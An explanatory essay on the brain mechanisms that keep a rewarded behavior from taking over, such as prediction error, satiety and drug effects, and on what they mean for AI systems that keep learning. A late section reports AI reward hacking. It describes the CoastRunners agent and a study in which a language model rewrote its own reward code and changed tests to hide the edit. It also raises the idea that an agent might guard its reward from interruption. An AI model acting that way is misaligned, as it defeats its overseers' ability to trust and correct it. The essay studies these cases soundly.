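# How brains keep one rewarded behavior from taking over, and what this suggests for AI systems that keep learning

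## How rewarded behavior can feed itself

Reinforcement is the strengthening of a behavior by what follows it. A dog that gets a biscuit for sitting sits more often. The psychologist Edward Thorndike gave this rule its classic form, the law of effect, after experiments with cats solving puzzles. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes the law as holding that animals come to repeat actions with pleasant outcomes and drop actions with unpleasant ones. Engineers later wrote the same rule as an algorithm, called reinforcement learning, and have used it to train machines to play backgammon, match drivers with passengers and complete code.

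Under this rule, a rewarded action becomes more likely, so the learner performs it more often, earns more reward for it, and becomes even more likely to perform it. This self-reinforcing loop is an example of positive feedback, in which a change causes more of the same change. In negative feedback, a change triggers something that opposes it, as when a room warms up and the thermostat turns the heating off.

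Most animals do not spend their lives repeating the first behavior that rewarded them, so something must hold the self-reinforcing loop back. A limiting mechanism is anything that weakens, caps or interrupts such a loop as it grows. Brains have several, and whether AI systems have the same ones has begun to matter in practice, because a few systems now keep learning from reward after release.

### Expectation and error

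A policy is the rule, learned or built in, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Someone who cycles to work on four dry mornings out of five and takes the bus whenever it rains has a policy, even if they have never thought about it. Value is the reward a learner expects to follow from a situation or an action. A café where lunch is usually good has a high value at noon, before any food arrives. The reward prediction error is the reward received minus the reward expected. An employee who expects a bonus of 500 and gets 700 has an error of +200. The error is zero if the bonus is 500, and −500 if it never comes.

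The psychologist Leon Kamin found evidence that learning depends on the error more than on the reward itself. A rat first learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then adds a sound to the light, and the food follows as before. Even after many of these pairings, the rat's behavior shows that it has learned nothing about the sound. Psychologists call this effect blocking, and they explain it by the error: the light already predicted the food in full, so there was no error for the sound to reduce.

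The Rescorla–Wagner model, the most influential formal account of such results, changes the prediction on each trial by a fraction of the error. With a reward of 1 and a fraction of one half, the prediction rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875 over three trials, while the error shrinks from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and then 0.125. This is negative feedback, because the error raises the prediction and a higher prediction leaves a smaller error.

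In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the idea from whole trials to moments within a trial. Their temporal-difference error at time *t* is

δ(*t*) = *r*(*t*) + γ*V*(*t* + 1) − *V*(*t*)

where *r* is the reward, *V* is the learned value, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a light comes on and a drop of juice worth 1 follows a step later, with γ set to 1. Before any learning every value is 0, and the error is 1 when the juice arrives. After learning, the light has a value of 1. Its unannounced appearance now produces the error of 1, and the juice produces 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice fails to come, the error at that moment is −1.

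Dopamine neurons, midbrain cells that send signals to regions involved in motivation and action, behave in much this way. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared the formula with recordings from single neurons in monkeys that learned to touch a lever for juice when a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired the burst after the light instead and did not respond to the juice. When a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing dropped below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due. Between 55 and 80 percent of the recorded neurons responded in this way. According to *Dopamine neurons report an error in the temporal prediction of reward* (1998), rewards also produce long-term changes in many behaviors when they differ from what was predicted,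 but not when they match it.

Even a striking correlation does not show that the bursts are a teaching signal. Better evidence comes from a blocking experiment in rats that Dudhabhate and Costa describe. Steinberg and colleagues used light to switch on dopamine neurons, a technique known as optogenetics. This acted as an artificial error signal, and the rats learned about a cue when blocking would otherwise have prevented it.

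Researchers are still studying how the brain computes the error. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) reports that Naoshige Uchida's team at Harvard found a circuit in mice that approximates the subtraction in the formula. Stimulating one type of neuron in the striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine, excited dopamine neurons and then, after a short delay, inhibited them. The circuit thus in effect subtracted recent signals from current ones, and it did so even in untrained mice.

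Other findings fit less well. In The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward*, the neuroscientist Luke Coddington points out that responses to the reward usually shrink with training but remain sizeable. If so, expectation reduces the signal without eliminating it. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic challenge in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*. They trained thirsty mice to link a tone with sugar water, with rewards either 60 or 600 seconds apart. The first group needed about 94 pairings to learn and the second about 9, so both took about the same total time. Standard error-based models treat the learning rate as a free setting and do not predict this. If the rule also held for actions, which Burke and colleagues did not test in these mice, a behavior that was rewarded ten times as often would not grow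 strong ten times as fast. This would be a further limit on the loop that the standard algorithms lack.

### Two actions that pay the same

A very small learner is enough to show both the loop and the effect of expectation on it. It has two actions, A and B, and each always pays 1. Its policy has one adjustable number, θ, and the probability of A is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

which is the two-action case of the softmax, a common formula for turning preferences into probabilities. At θ = 0 the odds are 50:50. After each action the learner multiplies the reward by the step size and by a slope, and adds the result to θ. The slope is 1 − *p* after A and −*p* after B. This is the simplest of the policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly in proportion to the reward.

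If the step size is 1 and the first action is A, θ rises from 0 to 0.5, and the probability of A rises from 50 to about 62 percent. Taking A a second time raises it to about 71 percent. B would have gained just as much if it had come first, so A leads only because it was the action taken.

On average, though, θ does not drift in either direction. At 62 percent, A comes up 62 times in a hundred and adds 0.38 each time, while B comes up 38 times and subtracts 0.62, so the two cancel. They also cancel at every other value of *p*. The policy becomes lopsided because the steps differ in size. Near 50:50, each action moves θ by about half a unit. At 99 percent, nearly every action is A, and each A moves θ by only 0.01, so the policy hardly changes until a rare B moves θ back by 0.99. The learner therefore passes quickly through the middle, and in a long run it spends almost all its time close to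 "always A" or "always B".

If the learner subtracts the reward it expects, which is 1, before each update, the multiplier becomes 1 − 1 = 0 and θ doesn't change. A fully expected reward therefore produces no learning. This is the first limiting mechanism, but it only stops further growth and doesn't reverse earlier growth. A policy that was already choosing A 95 percent of the time when the expected reward reached 1 would stay at 95 percent.

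Engineers call the subtracted quantity a baseline, and they long valued it mainly for making training less noisy. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, showed that it can also affect which action a learner settles on. They gave a learner two actions with rewards of 1 and 0 and set the baseline at −1, so even the action with no reward looked better than expected. They used the natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each update by the probability of the action taken and so keeps taking large steps when the learner is nearly certain to choose one action. They did 100 runs at each of three step sizes. From the smallest step size to the largest, 5, 14 and 22 percent of runs settled on the action with no reward. Chung and colleagues also proved that such a learner can go on choosing the worse action forever. They call this tendency to repeat whatever action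 was just taken, regardless of its quality, committal behavior.

Whether the trap is permanent depends on how fast the probability of B falls. Under the plain rule, if A keeps being chosen, that probability falls roughly as one over the number of steps, which is slow enough that B is certain to be chosen again eventually. Under the natural gradient, it falls exponentially, and B may never be chosen again. Replacing the low baseline with the expected reward removed the problem in Chung and colleagues' three-action test, and *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) showed that this baseline can ensure that the natural gradient reaches the best policy.

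The protection is incomplete when some actions fail. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a small simulation of GRPO, a training method for language models that uses the average score of a group of sampled answers as its baseline. The simulation had some wrong answers and three equally correct ones, which started out equally likely. One correct answer took over in all five runs; the first did so in three runs and each of the others in one. Wrong answers in the group pull the average below 1, the score for a correct answer, so every correct answer beats the baseline, and the one that happens to be sampled most often gains most. Nothing in the method restores the balance afterwards. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) gives a mathematical account in which any mix of correct answers is equally stable under GRPO, and sampling noise shifts the policy until only one or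 a few remain.

### Three meanings of "taking over"

A behavior can take over by crowding out other behavior. Schultz and colleagues note that rats that can press a bar to stimulate their own brains often prefer this to food and sex. A behavior can also persist after its outcome is no longer wanted, as when someone who is full keeps eating crisps because the bowl is within reach. And it can persist despite harm. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* reviews work in which mice learned to press a lever that activated their own dopamine neurons, and some kept pressing it even when the stimulation came with a shock to the feet.

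Evidence of one kind of persistence is poor evidence of another. Practice crowds out much of a concert pianist's life, but the pianist may still want the result and come to no harm. Counting choices reveals crowding out. To detect the second kind, an experimenter has to make the outcome unwanted and see whether the action declines. To detect the third, the experimenter has to add a penalty. The two-action learner can show only crowding out, because its outcome never loses its value and neither action does any harm.

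### Learners that go on learning

A continual learner is an AI system that keeps changing its weights or its stored memory from experience after release. Weights are the numbers in a neural network that are set by training. Stored memory may be as simple as a file of notes that the system writes and later reads. Rewarded behavior can reinforce itself through either one. For example, an agent that notes that a method worked will tend to try it next time, and if it works again, the agent has another note in its favor.

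Rewarded behavior can feed itself because a learner's behavior affects the data it learns from. A network trained on a fixed set of photographs sees the same photographs whatever it does, but a reinforcement learner sees the results only of the actions it takes. If the reward for B in the example became 2, a learner that chose B once in a hundred times would be slow to find out. Chung and colleagues describe a vicious cycle in which a bad update makes the policy worse, and the worse policy then produces worse updates. They showed that the learner escapes this cycle if every action keeps a large enough chance of being chosen. A learner's behavior can also change the world it learns from. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) gives the example of a recommendation system that changes what its users like by repeatedly suggesting one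 sort of content.

Few products in 2026 change their weights this way. Weights typically stay frozen while a generative model is in use, and what people describe as learning is usually the model responding to its instructions and context (S&P Global, 2026). Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that telling a chatbot it did well does not change its weights. Behdin and colleagues describe two exceptions that train on live feedback: the code-completion tool Cursor Tab and the ride-hailing company Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* attributes companies' general reluctance to a lack of trust, since a company would need good answers on forgetting, data poisoning and rollback before letting a model alter itself routinely. Many safety techniques for evaluating and aligning models also assume a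 single static model, according to the talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, but a continual learner may have changed since its last test.

### What counts as a counterpart

Engineers often borrow words from biology, but a shared word is little evidence that two mechanisms are alike. A limit in a machine is a true counterpart of a limit in the brain only if it measures the same quantity and has the same effect on behavior or learning. A cap that halts an agent after a hundred requests may stop it as surely as a full stomach stops a meal, but it measures a different quantity. It counts requests, so it would halt the agent at the same point whether the agent had everything it needed or nothing.

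In the standard account of dopamine, as in a learning algorithm with a baseline, the reward prediction error is the reward received minus the reward expected, and it determines the size of each learning update. An animal builds its expectation from past experience, whereas GRPO calculates a new one by averaging the rewards for each group of answers.

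## Electrodes and drugs that supply the reward signal directly

In the two-action example, learning stopped once the expected reward matched the actual one. That limit works only if the learner can subtract its expectation from the reward. An animal can do this with food, and food also fills the stomach, so an animal that has eaten enough stops working for more. An electrode or a drug can raise the dopamine signal without being limited by either the subtraction or fullness. Experimenters have used electrodes and drugs to find out which limits still hold.

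### A lever wired to the brain

In the early 1950s James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University in Montreal, was giving a rat quarter-second electrical shocks through an electrode in its brain. He noticed that the rat kept returning to the part of the enclosure where it had received the last shock, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999). *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reports what happened when rats could shock themselves by pressing a lever. For the first three hours each press sent current through the electrode, and for the next 30 minutes the lever did nothing, according to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*. The researchers compared how much of the time each rat spent pressing in the two periods. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the front of the brain, pressed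 steadily while the lever worked. One pressed 1,920 times an hour, according to The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies* (2021). At some other sites the current made no difference, and at a few the rats avoided it.

Olds (1958) reported in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* that rats with electrodes at the back of the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain that helps control hunger and other drives, often pressed a pedal 5,000 times an hour for current. With no current, a rat stepped on the pedal about 25 times in its first hour, because the pedal lay in front of the only opening in the box, and about five times an hour after that. Hungry rats also ran a maze to get the current. Their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on the first day and 12 seconds on the fourth, before any current that day could have increased their motivation. In another test, well-fed rats crossed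 an electrified grid to get the current.

How long a rat kept pressing the lever depended on where the electrode was. One with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes in the forebrain slowed down. A rat that pressed 1,000 times when it had the lever for one hour a day pressed only 1,000 times a day, or about 42 times an hour, when the lever was always available. Olds took this as genuine satiation.

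Many of Olds's rats pressed faster when they were hungry, though only at certain strengths of current. At one such strength, a rat pressed three times as often when hungry as when full. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that every rat that ate when stimulated at a site in this region also stimulated itself at a high rate, and that going without food often raised the rate further. The electrode apparently stimulated circuits that normally respond to food. Negative feedback normally limits eating, because hunger makes food more rewarding and eating reduces hunger. Hunger can also make a rat press more for current, but pressing doesn't reduce the hunger because it puts no food in the stomach.

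None of the rats in the original experiments died, according to The Next Web, although people often retell the experiments as stories of rats that pressed until they starved. The starvation result came from *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation* (Routtenberg and Lindy, 1965). The rats could eat during only one hour a day, when they could press one lever for food or another for stimulation. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they did not eat enough to live, while rats with septal electrodes continued to press for food. This is an extreme case of crowding out, but it depended on the schedule. Time spent on stimulation left less time for eating, and a rat that became hungrier afterwards could not eat until the next day. The result does not show that a rat with food always available would starve.

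Electrical current also excites any cells and passing fibres near the electrode, so the early experiments could not show that dopamine was responsible. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) used light instead. They made dopamine neurons in the substantia nigra, a part of the midbrain, sensitive to a laser, and gave the mice two levers, one of which switched the laser on for five seconds. The mice learned to press that lever even though they were not hungry or thirsty and had never pressed a lever for food. Control mice whose neurons did not respond to the laser failed to learn this.

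To test for satiety, Rossi and colleagues gave eight trained mice two one-hour sessions about five minutes apart. The mice pressed as much in the second hour as in the first. Pressing for food normally declines as an animal fills up, but the researchers took that comparison from earlier work and did not run their own food group. Two hours is also much shorter than the day-long sessions Olds used.

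Other tests in the same mice make the behavior look less like a runaway loop. When a stimulation required three or five presses instead of one, the mice pressed more and got about the same number of stimulations. Rossi and colleagues suggest that the mice were regulating the rate of stimulation. If so, something kept that rate from rising even though the mice were not sated. When the requirement rose by five presses after every stimulation, they soon cut back. When the laser stopped working, they gave up faster than animals usually do when food stops coming. When the laser stayed on for as long as the mouse held the lever down, the mice learned to make shorter presses, which is hard to explain if the stimulation simply felt good while it lasted. So satiety no longer limited the mice, but they still responded to how many presses were required and whether pressing worked.

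### Redish's model

In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), A. David Redish, a neuroscientist at the University of Minnesota, worked out what would happen if a drug's reward signal did not shrink as the drug became expected. Cocaine raises dopamine chemically. If dopamine carries the temporal-difference error, Redish reasoned, each dose should produce a positive error that no amount of learning can remove.

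He called the size of this extra signal *D*. With no delay and nothing of value after the dose, his equation reduces to

δ = max(*R* − *V* + *D*, *D*)

where *R* is the ordinary reward from the drug, *V* is the value already learned, and "max" means the larger of the two quantities. After each dose, *V* increases by the learning rate times δ.

The "max" in Redish's rule keeps *V* rising with every dose. Suppose that *R* is 1, the learning rate is 0.1 and *D* is 0.5. If the drug merely added 0.5 to the error, *V* would rise until 1 − *V* + 0.5 reached zero and settle at 1.5, so the learner would overvalue the drug by half. Under Redish's rule, the error cannot fall below 0.5, so each dose adds at least 0.05 to *V*, however high *V* is.

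| Number of rewards or doses | Value of a natural reward of 1 | Value if *D* is simply added | Value under Redish's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 50.5 |

The two drug columns are the same for the first ten doses. They separate only when expectation would normally begin to push the error below *D*. The model therefore depends on the assumption that the brain cannot offset the drug's signal with an equally large negative one. Redish gives some support for this, pointing out that dopamine neurons fall silent when an expected reward fails to come, but that this drop in firing is much smaller than the burst that follows an unexpected reward.

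A learner that values the drug at 50 can still choose a large enough alternative, because it compares the drug with whatever else is on offer. In Redish's simulations, where *D* was only 0.025, the modelled user chose the drug more often after 750 actions than after 250, but less often when the other reward was bigger. Raising the cost reduced choices of both the drug and the natural reward, but choices of the drug fell about half as steeply. The difference grew with use because the drug's value kept rising relative to the same cost. Redish therefore concluded that rewarding users for staying off a drug should work best early on.

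He called it "highly unlikely" that values in a real brain grow forever, because the brain compensates for repeated exposure. He therefore ran another version in which each dose reduced the effect of all rewards and drugs by 1 percent. In the example above, the increases of 0.05 would then shrink with each dose and could never add up to more than about 5. The simulated user behaved much as before even though every value stayed finite, so a drug can become overvalued even if its value eventually stops growing.

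### Can cocaine defeat blocking?

Redish could test the idea with Kamin's blocking experiment, in which a sound is added to a light that already predicts the reward. If the reward is food worth 1 and the light already has a value of 1, the error is zero and the sound gains no value. If the reward is cocaine and *D* is 0.5, the error is still at least 0.5, so blocking should fail. At a learning rate of 0.1, the sound would gain at least 0.05 with every pairing and reach a value of 1 or more after 20 pairings.

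The first test contradicted the 2004 model. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007) used rats that gave themselves cocaine and measured how well each cue later revived their drug-seeking. Blocking was intact, meaning that the rats learned little about a cue that arrived when another already predicted the cocaine. A second result, from Marks and colleagues in 2010, was also hard to reconcile with the model. According to Redish's *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (2021), they trained rats to press two levers for the same dose of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose on the other. Under the 2004 model, the remaining lever should have gained value with every dose, however small, whereas in an ordinary learner it should have lost value because it now delivered less cocaine than expected.

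In *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009), Dezfouli and colleagues replied by changing the equations. They assumed that long exposure to the drug makes the brain's reward system less sensitive. In their model, the learner compares each reward with a running threshold, which the drug gradually raises. The model does produce blocking with cocaine, and still reproduces drug-seeking under punishment. But it gives up the feature that made Redish's prediction distinctive, an error that learning can never cancel.

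Another reply was that cocaine was the wrong drug to test. Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, point out that cocaine raises dopamine by stopping cells from taking it back up after release, but makes dopamine neurons fire less. Nicotine increases the brief bursts of firing that resemble prediction errors. A drug could therefore greatly increase dopamine without imitating the teaching signal.

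In one experiment, 134 rats received either food or nicotine as a reward. For ten days, some rats in each group received the reward along with a first cue, while the others received the cue and the reward separately. For the next four days, a second cue accompanied the reward for all the rats. Finally, the rats could press a lever that turned on only the second cue. The rats given food showed blocking. Those that had received food along with the first cue made 59 percent of their presses on that lever, compared with 69 percent for the others. With nicotine, the corresponding figures were 57 and 55 percent, so there was no sign of blocking.

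The nicotine rats also showed little sign of learning about the second cue. Neither nicotine group pressed for it reliably more than the 50 percent expected by chance, and a rat that has learned nothing about a cue can't show whether something blocked that learning. The direct comparison between food and nicotine was not statistically significant either. Jaffe and colleagues then found that the seven rats that had responded most to the first nicotine cue made 74 percent of their presses for the second, against 50 percent for the rats that had responded least to the first. With food, the equivalent groups hardly differed, at 65 and 66 percent.

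Redish treats this as a success for the model, arguing that only some animals come to overvalue a drug. The pattern does fit, but the researchers picked out those seven rats by their behavior after training, and no rat received both rewards. The experiment therefore can't show that the same animal learns normally about food and abnormally about nicotine.

Another of the model's predictions was better supported. With a natural reward, the dopamine burst moves to the cue during training, but Redish expected a drug to produce one burst at the cue and another when the drug arrived, because each dose produces *D* again. He cited an experiment in which a cue for cocaine and the cocaine itself each raised dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum. A later study by Aragona and colleagues (2009) also found two surges, but the cue's was in the core of the nucleus accumbens and the drug's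 was in its shell. If the two areas are involved in different kinds of learning, the drug's surge may not add to the value of the action that earned the drug.

Steinberg's experiment with light-activated dopamine neurons shows that a signal can overcome blocking if expectation doesn't cancel it. Whether a drug supplies such a signal depends on its chemistry, and most of the behavioral evidence suggests that cocaine does not.

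### Parkinson's drugs and missed disappointments

A drug can also weaken the other half of the error signal, the brief pause in dopamine firing that marks a disappointing outcome. Parkinson's disease kills dopamine neurons, and one common treatment is a dopamine agonist, a drug that acts on dopamine receptors in place of dopamine. Because an agonist stays on the receptors for hours, the cells that receive the signal may barely respond to the pause. The patient would then learn less from bad outcomes while still learning from good ones.

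A simple calculation shows why that matters for gambling. Suppose that a game pays 1 on 40 percent of plays and costs 1 on the other 60 percent. The average result is a loss of 0.2, and a learner that gives equal weight to good and bad surprises will settle on that value. If negative errors count for only a fifth as much, the learned value settles where

0.4 × (1 − *V*) = 0.2 × 0.6 × (1 + *V*)

which gives a *V* of about +0.54. The player has seen every loss and still comes to value a losing game as if it paid. Unlike the value in Redish's model, this one stops growing, because expectation still works. It just stops in the wrong place.

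Frank, Seeberger and O'Reilly (2004), in *By Carrot or by Stick*, found a shift of this kind in people with Parkinson's disease. The participants learned by trial and error to choose between paired symbols. In the easiest pair, one symbol was correct 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. The experimenters then put those two symbols into new pairs to test whether each person had learned to pick the good one or to avoid the bad one. Patients off their medication were better at avoiding the bad symbol, while those on medication were better at picking the good one. Frank and colleagues explained this with a model in which pauses in dopamine strengthen a pathway that holds actions back, and medication fills in the pauses. The patients took their usual dopamine medication, though, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of agonists.

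Evidence from other groups is mixed. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* (Lan and Browning, 2022) describes an experiment comparing people who had taken L-DOPA, which the body turns into dopamine, with people who had taken a dopamine blocker. The L-DOPA group showed larger error signals in the striatum and chose the best-paying option more often. The paper also describes a study in which six weeks on the agonist pramipexole improved depressed patients' symptoms but did not change how they learned from reward, though the study had no placebo group.

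The largest survey of the problem in patients is DOMINION, which Weintraub and colleagues published in 2010 as *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease*. It covered 3,090 people under treatment in the United States and Canada. Compulsive buying affected 5.7 percent of them and problem gambling 5.0 percent, and the survey also asked about binge eating and compulsive sexual behavior. At least one of these four problems affected 17.1 percent of the patients on an agonist and 6.9 percent of the rest. A survey at one point in time can't prove that the drugs caused the difference, because doctors don't prescribe agonists at random. It also doesn't explain why about five in six patients on an agonist had none of these problems. Weaker learning from losses may make someone vulnerable to compulsive gambling without being enough to cause it.

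### Machines that can reach their own reward

The AI term "wireheading" traces back to the wire in the rat's head. Larry Niven's 1969 story "Death by Ecstasy" introduced the word "wirehead", according to The Next Web, and AI researchers now use "wireheading" for an agent that gets its reward by taking control of the reward signal. The Next Web also applies the term to agents that exploit a badly chosen reward, a problem better known as reward hacking. For example, a robot rewarded for each litre of cleaning fluid it uses is reward hacking if it pours the fluid down the sink, but wireheading if it edits the number recording how much it has used.

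The most famous early example is of the first kind. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent they had trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress towards the finish. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored about 20 percent more on average than human players.

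The boat's behavior superficially resembles that of Olds's rats, but the agent's reward prediction was working normally. Once the agent could predict the points from each lap, the prediction error would have been close to zero and the circling would have stopped gaining strength. The circling stayed at full strength because the lagoon never ran out of targets and the agent had nothing like satiety to make the points worth less as they accumulated.

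An agent with full control of its reward would not necessarily reproduce Redish's loop. If it sets its reward to the highest permitted value, say 100, and leaves it there, the learned value climbs to 100 and the error falls to zero. Learning then stops, and tampering remains the agent's learned behavior. To keep the error positive, the agent would have to keep raising the reward, which is possible only if the reward has no upper limit. The counterpart of *D* would be a fault that wrote a positive number into the error after the subtraction. Capping the reward would not protect against this fault, because the extra signal enters later.

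Language models have tampered with their own reward in tests. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a series of tasks in which it could score well by increasingly serious cheating, from flattering the user to altering a checklist. They then gave it a task where it could reach the code that calculated its reward. It rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also changed the tests that might have revealed the edit. A model without the earlier training in cheating never rewrote the code in 100,000 trials. Because the researchers had not trained the model on the final task, the result shows that tampering can first occur before it has earned any reward. The experiment did not measure how quickly tampering would grow if the model then learned from the reward it had given itself.

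According to The Next Web, the philosopher Nick Bostrom has conjectured that a highly capable agent of this kind might devote its abilities to protecting its source of reward from anyone who could interrupt it. This assumes that the agent wants the reward signal, but *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* argues that a planning agent need not want it. The paper considers an agent that learns a model of the world, learns which things in that world tend to come with reward, and chooses plans by those learned values. It can't consult the true reward function while planning. Reward shapes what such an agent wants without necessarily making it want reward itself. Similarly, people who love their children because of how their brains learned don't usually want the brain signal in place of the children.

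Whether the agent comes to want the signal then depends on what gets the credit when a reward is better than expected. The essay gives two reasons why the signal will often not get it. The first is that credit tends to go to whatever came just before the prediction error, and the signal does not come before itself. The second is blocking. A child learns that sweets predict a pleasant result, and learns much later that certain brain activity predicts it equally well. By then the sweets already predict the reward, so there is no error left to make the brain activity desirable. The essay concludes that the agent is more likely to want the signal weakly, alongside other things, than to want nothing else. It also suggests finding the agent's internal representation of the reward signal and fixing its value at neutral, but does not explain how to find it.

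The drug experiments show a gap in the argument from blocking, which holds only while the reward matches the prediction. If an agent that usually earns 1 tampers with its reward by accident and receives 100, the prediction error is 99, and whatever it had just done or thought about gets the credit. Knowing that it can tamper may be harmless to an agent that has never done so. After the first time, a continual learner would be more likely to tamper again, while the error would change nothing in a model with frozen weights and no stored memory.

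## How a meal ends

A rat may press a lever for brain stimulation for more than a day, but it does not eat for that long, because eating triggers signals that make further eating less likely. These signals produce satiety, a state in which an animal wants less of what it has consumed. Physiologists have traced much of this negative feedback from the mouth to the brain.

### From the first bite to the last

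Hunger depends heavily on AgRP neurons, a small group of cells in the hypothalamus. They become more active over hours without food, partly because the hormone ghrelin rises while leptin and insulin fall. According to *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* (2019), stimulating these neurons makes an animal search for food and eat intensely, and silencing them can make it starve.

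Yet AgRP neurons go quiet within seconds when a hungry animal sees or smells food, often before it has taken a bite, and they stay quiet during the meal. It was therefore unclear how they could drive eating. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* (2016) showed that their effect outlasts their firing. Stimulating them for one minute before food arrived was enough to make mice eat more. The effect built up over 30 to 60 minutes of stimulation, until the mice ate nearly as much as mice that had fasted overnight.

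The rest of the body also prepares early. Before an animal swallows anything, it secretes saliva, digestive enzymes and some insulin, according to *Neural and hormonal mechanisms of appetite regulation during eating* (2025). The early insulin helps keep blood sugar steady.

Within seconds of food entering the mouth, a pleasant taste encourages another bite, but signals from the mouth also begin to restrain eating. Ly, Oh and colleagues (2023) reported in *Sequential appetite suppression by oral and visceral feedback to the brainstem* that signals from the mouth and then the gut suppress appetite through the brainstem, the part of the brain that joins the spinal cord. The stomach starts to stretch within the first minute or so. Over the following minutes, nutrients reach the small intestine, which releases hormones such as cholecystokinin (CCK). The vagus nerve carries information about stretch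 and nutrients to the brainstem, and CCK acts on its fibres, according to *Neurochemical Basis of Inter-Organ Crosstalk in Health and Obesity* (2023).

In *Genetically and functionally defined NTS to PBN brain circuits mediating anorexia*, Roman, Derkach and Palmiter (2016) found two groups of neurons in mice that excite appetite-suppressing cells in the parabrachial nucleus, a brainstem area. Both groups are in the nucleus of the solitary tract, where the vagus nerve enters the brainstem. Mice ate less when the researchers activated either group, and lost weight when the activation continued. The sight of food can also silence the hunger neurons, but they stay silent after a meal only if signals from the gut indicate that enough food has arrived (*Ghrelin signalling in AgRP neurons links metabolic state to the sensory regulation*, 2023).

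The body absorbs most of a meal after eating ends, so an animal that waited for absorption before stopping would eat far too much. Suppose someone needs 600 calories, eats 50 a minute, and registers each mouthful 20 minutes after swallowing it. They have eaten enough after 12 minutes, but their body doesn't register 600 calories until minute 32, when they have eaten 1,600. The excess of 1,000 calories is the speed of eating multiplied by the delay. Taste and stomach stretch reduce the excess because the brain senses them early, but it can only use them to predict the food's effects after absorption.

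### The banana and the peanut

General fullness makes all food less attractive, but a separate effect reduces the appeal mainly of the food an animal has just eaten. In *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity*, Rolls (2021) describes discovering this effect while recording from a neuron in a monkey's lateral hypothalamus. The neuron responded to the sight of food and to a sweet taste, but stopped responding once the monkey had consumed all it wanted of the sweet food. Rolls then took a peanut out of his pocket, and the neuron responded strongly. The monkey ate the peanut and then its fill of banana, after which the neuron no longer responded to banana but still responded to peanuts.

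This effect is called sensory-specific satiety. Rolls and colleagues later found it in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that represents how rewarding a food is. In one experiment, a monkey drank glucose solution until it refused more. A neuron's response to glucose fell as the monkey drank, but its response to blackcurrant juice did not. Neurons at earlier stages of taste processing kept responding to a food the monkey no longer wanted, so a full animal can still recognize that food. Rolls thinks the orbitofrontal response falls probably because the connections into those neurons weaken temporarily, over about the length of a meal.

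That could help explain why Olds's rats pressed longest with electrodes in the hypothalamus. If satiety acts on the inputs to reward neurons, a current that excites those neurons directly will bypass it. This explanation is tentative, partly because Rolls argues that taste and reward are organized differently in rodents and primates.

A limit tied to one food leads to a different meal than general fullness does. In a simple example, an animal values a banana at 5 and a handful of peanuts at 3, always eats whichever it values more, and stops when neither has any value left. If every portion lowers the value of both foods by 1, the animal eats five bananas and no peanuts. If each portion lowers only the value of the food eaten, the animal eats two bananas, which brings both foods to 3, and then alternates between them until it has eaten five bananas and three handfuls of peanuts in total.

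General fullness ends the meal without changing which food the animal prefers. Sensory-specific satiety changes the preference, which keeps one food from crowding out the rest but leads the animal to eat more in total. Rolls and colleagues found that people also ate more when a meal offered more variety. Switching also helps the animal learn, because if it keeps trying other foods, it will notice if one of them has improved.

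People show the effect after very small amounts. In *Savoring Satiety*, Simon, Müller and colleagues (2025) gave 23 people who had skipped breakfast repeated one-millilitre tastes of glucose solution and water while scanning their brains. The whole session, including rinses, involved less than 100 millilitres of liquid, too little to fill anyone's stomach. Ratings of the glucose fell by about 0.12 points per taste on a nine-point scale, while ratings of the water rose by about 0.07. In the second half, participants could choose between the two, and all of them chose water every time. The design favored water, though, because participants had to taste more glucose between choices.

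People with weaker sensory-specific satiety might eat larger meals and gain weight, but the evidence for this is inconclusive. Simon and colleagues note that most studies of people with obesity have found normal sensory-specific satiety, as have studies of obese animals, although one study in people found it reduced. Only one participant in their own study had a body mass index above 30, the usual threshold for obesity, which is too few to settle the question.

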